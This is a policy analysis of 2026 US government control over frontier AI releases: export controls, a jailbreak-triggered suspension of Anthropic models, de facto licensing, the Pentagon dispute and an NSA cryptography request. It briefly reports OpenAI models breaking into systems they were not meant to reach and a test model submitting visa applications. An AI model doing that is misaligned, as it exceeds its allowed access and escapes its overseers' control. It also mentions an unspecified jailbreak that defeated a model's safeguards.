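Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside the more powerful Mythos 5. Fable was the public version, and its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Someone then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and officials feared that it would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause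 the releases.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

US export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if it happens in California. This is why the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company that sells access over the internet can't quickly sort all its users by nationality, so the safe way to obey an order about foreigners was to switch the models off. Transformer argues that the administration knew this and used export controls to block Fable for everyone, Americans included.

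Commerce can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has done so fairly regularly with chips bound for China, as Just Security explains. Applying this method to a model already on sale was new. The research firm Gartner said no government had before blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June to the Commerce Secretary, said that this appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.

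According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter gave two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the second an odd choice because that section concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay adds that an exception in the regulations might have given Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the controls.

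The first ground looks stronger, since a model that can break into computer systems could reasonably count as an "emerging technology" that matters to national security. But the dispute ended in negotiation, which left the legal objections unresolved. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June, 18 days after the restrictions began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

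### Was the danger real?

The official quoted by Axios said the government sent the letter because it had to harden its national security systems before the public could have the model, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had made the same argument for Glasswing in April. That argument also explains why the government cleared the more powerful Mythos 5 first. A small group of known defenders is easier to watch than the public, and a jailbreak matters less if only trusted people can use the model.

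Alex Stamos, former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis, O'Brien reports. He had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint, which came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

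That is one expert's reading of one piece of research, and officials may have had other evidence. But Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders couldn't compare the expert's account with the government's. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of its models. If officials acted only because of the jailbreak, publishing their reasons would have been in their interest.

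### GPT-5.6 and the 20 customers

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later the company offered the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name.

The government cited no legal power for this, and OpenAI described it as a request. Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI wrote of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and then told the government who they were. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, which would have given the government a veto.

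O'Brien reports that OpenAI complied but said publicly that it didn't want the government to keep controlling access this way. It argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also said that uncertainty about the risks was one reason for a phased release, so some of the caution may have been OpenAI's own. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

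On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, 12 days after the limited one. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who was working on an AI bill, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with no law authorizing this and no oversight.

### Gold Eagle and the denial

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. A separate part of the June order had told the Treasury to set up such a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from government and companies, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration hadn't specified which agency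 would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

There is a good case for such a body. If several companies use powerful models to search the same software for flaws, they will find many of the same ones, and somebody has to decide which to fix first. Making that decision doesn't require the government to choose who may use a model.

Three days later, CNBC reported that it would do so. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could have the latest models. According to one person, Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access, and future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a requirement already in force for Glasswing and Daybreak, a slightly stronger claim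 than CNBC's source made.

A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that testing and meetings are voluntary. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," the official said.

The denial accurately describes the June order, but it is hard to believe as a description of what happened in June. Commerce had taken two models away from their users, and OpenAI had publicly attributed its limited launch to the government. The evidence for a continuing veto over partner lists is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources. But the order already lets officials "collaborate" in selecting partners, and if a company is afraid to refuse them, they could have a veto in practice without any change to the order's text.

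Some of the sharpest criticism came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers. He had earlier blamed Anthropic for alarming everyone about Mythos. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules. If a foreign model with similar abilities is available within weeks, restricting American models adds little time for repairs and mostly affects who gets those models.

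### A list without criteria, and rules without readers

By then many companies wanted to be trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls a place on the list perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A bank on the list can test its systems against a new model before criminals have it, and start building products with it before other banks do.

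But the list had no public criteria for admission, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted on 9 October. A rejected bank couldn't tell whether it had failed a security requirement, applied too late or offended someone. Competitors of an accepted bank couldn't tell whether it deserved its place.

The White House also kept the rules for reviewing models from the public. It announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework that the June order called for, but it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Although the tests and thresholds are classified, the framework itself isn't, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

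One provision that became known is that the framework doesn't restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the previews had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can schedule its tests and launches around them, while a start-up that hasn't may work for months before discovering that the government regards its model as covered. The start-up can't find out what compliance would cost, and this uncertainty is a burden on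 top of the cost itself. Publishing the framework would remove the uncertainty at almost no expense.

### Why call it licensing?

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". He used the phrase in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the law and national security publication Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives the fuller argument. A licensing authority decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public can get it. Conner argues that the president took over all three decisions without explicit authority from Congress. No single step created a licence, but every request after the letter to Anthropic carried an implicit threat.

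The two cases in June support this. Anthropic declined to pause its releases and lost both for over two weeks. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and was able to launch broadly 12 days later. These outcomes give other companies good reason to ask the government before releasing a model, even though the order calls participation voluntary.

But these are only two cases, and Commerce may have sent the letter because of the jailbreak, even if Anthropic had been cooperative. In that case, a company without a jailbreak would have little to fear. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to letting any president do this alone and in secret. Conner imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding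 back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but such evidence might not surface while the list and the reasons stay secret.

People with different politics reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendlier to the administration's approach to technology, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer, which thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, called it the worst version of a licence because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but not in this way.

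The June letter probably did not legally contradict the order's promise not to license, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The promise limits only the section on model review, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law the following week without breaching the order, and the promise did not protect companies from being told not to release a model.

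The June order also differs from the licences that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. Officials can withhold a licence by doing nothing, whereas the order lets a developer release a model unless the government finds and uses a legal power to stop the release. But this protection works only if companies rely on it, and OpenAI waited for permission that no law required.

An essay in Just Security suggests that such an order empowers both industry and the White House. The companies that take part get a say in the rules and a close relationship with the officials who apply them, while the White House gets early access to models and influence over their release. Smaller developers don't have these advantages. The benefits to participating companies would explain why they might object to the process and still join it.

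### What a published rule would supply

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the Model Safety Office example, finishes a model in the autumn of 2026 and wants to cooperate. It doesn't know the threshold, so it asks the NSA, which decides that the model is covered. Larkfield provides access for 30 days, then gives the model to partners the government helped choose. On day 60, officials ask it to wait longer. They don't have to explain why, and the order gives Larkfield no one to appeal to. Larkfield could release the model anyway, but it might then be treated as Anthropic was.

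If the government published its criteria, Larkfield could check its model against them before asking for approval, and a hospital could check whether it qualified as a partner. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the lack of criteria is a problem inside the government too, because the administration didn't seem to know in June what safety measures would satisfy it.

A deadline would have to cover the whole process, including the time that a model spends with trusted partners. It would also need a default that lets the developer release the model if officials haven't objected by the last day. Without that default, Larkfield could still be kept waiting after the deadline passed.

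Written reasons would let others test the government's claims. If Commerce had explained the danger in June, even in outline, Stamos and other experts could have argued about the evidence instead of guessing at it. Written reasons also make favouritism easier to spot, because an agency that clears one model and blocks a similar one has to explain the difference.

An appeal would let someone outside the agency reverse its decision. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. Courts are probably a more useful check than Congress on a restriction that lasts 18 days, because they can act on an urgent application, while Congress usually takes much longer.

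Defenders of secrecy usually argue that publishing the standard would help attackers or let developers train their models to pass the test. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to hide who decides, how long they have or where a company can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, and federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would check the classified assessments. At present the director of the NSA helps to set the standard and then applies it, with no outside validation.

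These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defence Department, whose agencies they would be checking. Those agencies would still make the final decision. Such a review could catch technical mistakes, but it would be less likely to stop an administration that wanted to punish a company.

### The five decisions, before and after

| Decision | Before April | In May | After July |
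|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Any company with the money | No change | No change |
| Who holds the weights | The developer | No change | The developer; the government can get access to covered models for up to 30 days before partners do |
| Who may release | The developer | The developer, with more companies agreeing to government tests | The developer in law; in practice the largest ones have reason to seek the government's consent |
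| Who gets access | Customers the developer accepts | For the most capable hacking models, partners the developer picks | Partners picked with the government, which according to CNBC's sources can veto them |
| Who can overrule | Courts; Commerce had export powers that it hadn't used in this way | No change | Commerce, by private letter; courts, if a company is willing to sue |

The government gained power over the release of new models and over early access to them, most of it within about six weeks. Control over training and possession of the models hardly changed. The government can examine a covered model, but the order refers only to "access" and doesn't require a developer to hand over a copy of the weights.

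On the evidence so far, control over early access became more concentrated. An organisation that Anthropic turned down as a Glasswing partner could still try OpenAI's Daybreak, whereas a White House veto over both companies' partners would let the government exclude it from both. A public agency with fair rules would have improved on Anthropic's private choice of partners, but the White House publishes neither its rules nor its reasons. Control would have become much more concentrated if the government had also decided who could train a model.

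Only some details of how the system works are known as of December 2026. At the end of September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. By 4 December Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

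The arrangement therefore still rests on executive action, which makes parts of it easy to undo. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models with a letter. But the export powers come from a statute, and since June every developer has known that Commerce is willing to use them on a model that people already use.

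## Defence and intelligence agencies' demands on AI companies in 2026

The June export letter was the US government's second use of a security power against Anthropic in 2026. In late February the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't lift two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The label rests on two statutes, and federal courts have found it unlawful under one and lawful under the other. The NSA also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. That request became known only in December, and no court has examined it.

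### What the department and Anthropic each wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the AI decide whom to kill. These limits existed only in the contract. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic couldn't see what anyone asked it, alter it or shut it down.

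In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

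At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

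Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and forbade any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for bookkeeping.

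### What the label does in law

Congress wrote the first of the two statutes, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, because it worried in 2010 that a global supply chain left military computer systems open to attack. Under this law, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on it or stop it working. A typical case would be a foreign manufacturer hiding a flaw in a router. The department's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

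The section lets the secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems and from equipment that others buy for those systems. It doesn't let the secretary exclude the supplier from other agencies or forbid defence contractors to have unrelated dealings with it.

Section 3252 lets the government exclude a US contractor without first going through the usual procedure. The secretary must still consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to committees of Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

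The department issued a separate label under section 4713 of the law on public contracts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. That power comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a statute it rarely used.

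| | Label under section 3252 | Label under section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the label for the time being | 8 April: judges decline to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Reporters expected the government to fight the ruling | Label in force; on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

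### Why the courts disagreed

In the California case, Lin (2026) first issued an order in March restoring the position as it was on the morning of 27 February. The order didn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. By the time of her main ruling in August, the government had produced its reasons, which were essentially a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the president and Hegseth announced their decisions.

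Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through hidden "backdoors". The government backed away from this claim in court, because nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which the memorandum attributed partly to the company's hostile manner in the press.

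The government's other actions didn't fit with a fear of sabotage either. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on the contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos with Amodei. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it the chance to respond. She also found that the label broke the statute, but she rejected a claim about the separation of powers. The ruling also covered final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.

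The appeals court in Washington gave the department much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. A request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November.

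The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. But they also treated the facts differently. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none, while the majority in Washington considered a reasonable fear of sabotage sufficient.

That fear makes more sense for future models than for those already in use. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, but the department will eventually want a newer one, which Anthropic will have trained. The department and its cloud suppliers test every new model before approving it. These tests should reveal crude refusals but might miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances. Every AI supplier poses this problem, and Anthropic differed mainly in saying openly which tasks it objected to. If stating an objection is enough to make a supplier a risk, a company that hides its objections looks safer, even though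 the department knows less about it.

### Should a vendor limit lawful military use?

The department's case is partly about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts interpret them, so an unelected company that adds its own limits is making policy for the armed forces. The department also worries that a commander could hardly depend on reaching a company executive in the middle of an operation. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

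*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military relies on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

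This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but it doesn't justify cutting a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military. A firm isn't free to refuse a government contract if refusing means losing much of its private business. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges described this as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, and thought it mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a conflict. They may have been right about the financial risk to Anthropic, but the loss also gives other AI companies a reason to drop their own limits before the department asks.

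Requiring that uses be "lawful" limits an agency less than it seems to, because the agency's own lawyers and staff usually make the first judgement about whether a use is legal. When the work is secret, theirs may be the only judgement. A senior NSA official said in August that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law and its internal rules, Defense One (2026) reported. Such checks are useful, but the agency's own employees make them. Amodei went further, objecting that a use can be legal only because lawmakers never imagined it. For example, software that combines millions of scattered records could be used to track people's lives in detail, even if the government had obtained each record lawfully.

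Anthropic's two limits were safety measures, and the department used a security power to punish the company for keeping them. The limits gave a private company some say over what an elected government did with its model. But they also ruled out mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, which would give a government much more power over its own citizens, and in January Amodei had published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The limits were a weak check on government power, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and the department could turn to other suppliers. A law that banned the two uses, or expressly allowed them, would bind every supplier and be made by people voters can remove.

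### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read the encrypted data. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making faster progress than expected on this kind of mathematics. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they hadn't done so.

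The administration then asked the companies to pause the work, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times first reported this on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Times's account, which says that the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

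Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. That is probably the best argument for a pause, because China can't steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. On 2 December the NSA had also urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement doesn't rule out a narrower request, since a pause in one line of research at two companies would hardly slow AI as a whole. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell what the agency asked for.

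In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies planned to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

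In their statement, the companies neither confirmed nor denied a request to pause. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. But they defended testing what their models can do in cryptography, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited a cryptographer who had just argued against slowing such research. The companies seem to have accepted the government's wishes about secrecy while politely resisting the idea that they should stop looking for weaknesses.

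### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT, won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of her field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing down discovery itself, a distinction that a worried official might miss. Goldwasser thinks this caution is essential, especially when people need time to make repairs.

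Cryptographers can't prove that most encryption is safe, so they come to trust a method after capable people have spent years trying and failing to break it. Goldwasser argues that less research means fewer such attempts, and that users may go on trusting a method that a hostile government has already broken. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

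How much a pause would help depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries and how long the repairs take. Anthropic and OpenAI call their own schedule aggressive, and it runs into 2027. A small bank or a hospital will probably need longer. A pause that covered everyone's repairs might therefore have to last years, but Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about half a year behind. Goldwasser is probably right that a pause couldn't hold off adversaries for that long. A pause of a few weeks, while the companies tightened their security against theft, would be easier to justify.

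The proposed small team could also create a conflict of interest for the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. If all further research went through a team that worked closely with the NSA, the agency would be among the first to learn of any new attack and might have a large say in who else learned of it. As with early access to new models, it might be tempted to keep some attacks for its own use. However, the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected and followed it with specific guidance, which an agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would not have done. Still, Goldwasser wants the wider community of cryptographers involved alongside the companies and the security agencies, and the reported request gave that community no role.

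### A lawsuit and a private request

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because Hegseth had issued formal decisions under named statutes. The department gave Anthropic the documents behind its decision only after the company sued, and Michael had to explain his claims in court declarations. Anyone can now read and evaluate the department's reasons. In the Washington case, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

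These checks had limits. Lin blocked the first label within a month but took six months to issue her final ruling, and the second label remained in force throughout. A judge who defers to the government on national security may also uphold a decision based on weak evidence.

The NSA's request left far less to challenge. A company can refuse a request, so there may be no decision for a court to reverse, and a company that agrees has no reason to sue. The banks, software makers and independent cryptographers affected by the outcome took no part in the talks, which stayed secret for months. Public debate began only after the government's warning and the press reports that followed. VandeHei says the NSA's broader scrutiny of unreleased models is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", but considers the cooperation over encryption smart. The outcome may well have been good, but it depended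 on the judgement of a few officials and executives.

The companies had some power, since they published a statement that sided with a critic of slowing research, and there is no public evidence that the NSA threatened them. But a security agency's request was harder to refuse because they had already seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk and take its models offline, and an appeals court had upheld one of the labels.

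The weaknesses had to stay secret, but the NSA could have disclosed its request and the length of the pause without revealing the mathematics. Even section 3252, which Congress wrote to counter hostile powers, requires a written justification and notice to Congress.

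## Rules written by the companies and the charge of regulatory capture

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry, and six companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had criticised the restrictions on American models, called the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive proposed "regulatory capture", which means that a rule or regulator has come to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. The charge fits some of the proposed legislation, but it fits the voluntary pact better.

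### What the companies asked for

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He said that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the big AI companies.

In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down work at the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

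*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) then set out what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

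The waiting period addresses a gap in the Model Safety Office example, where Larkfield's staff could use an unreleased model to build its successor while the office was deciding whether to allow the model's public release. Under Amodei's plan, people would have two or three months to examine the model before anyone used it to build anything more powerful.

The November plan also goes further than the framework Anthropic published on 10 June. Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency that could block or delay the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Two days after the framework appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, although no such law was in place.

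An agreement between AI companies to hold back their next models could violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much to produce. By early October the industry was asking for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

Companies mainly need an antitrust exemption for the agreements that most resemble a cartel. Two companies can probably already warn each other about a failed safeguard lawfully, since this restricts competition very little. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But an agreement on when to release models does restrict competition, and customers would face delays and perhaps higher prices.

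Congress could remove most of the need for an exemption by setting the waiting period itself, since companies that obey the same law haven't made a private agreement. The terms would also be public. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's November plan to a broad exemption, even for someone who distrusts the companies behind both.

### The accord of 29 September

The executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September is mostly about vocabulary. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The safety promises are in a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

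Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the accord, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The accord also covers protections against models getting into systems they weren't meant to reach, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These protections were an obvious inclusion after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's models.

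Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage. Robles reported that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

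Five days later Trump named the leaders of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

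The Super Intelligence Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

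Until December the accord's promises had no dates. On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical controls on its models |
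| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the controls are supposed to monitor models' behavior.

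### Auditors, reports and breaches

Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay the bill. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, were paid from a common pool and knew that their measurements might be repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and their factories went on to pollute less.

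AI auditors have a harder job than pollution auditors in one respect. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a legal limit that applies to every factory, but the accord leaves each company to set its own minimum standards, so even an honest auditor could confirm that a company had met a weak standard. Auditors hired in December will also start a month before those standards are due.

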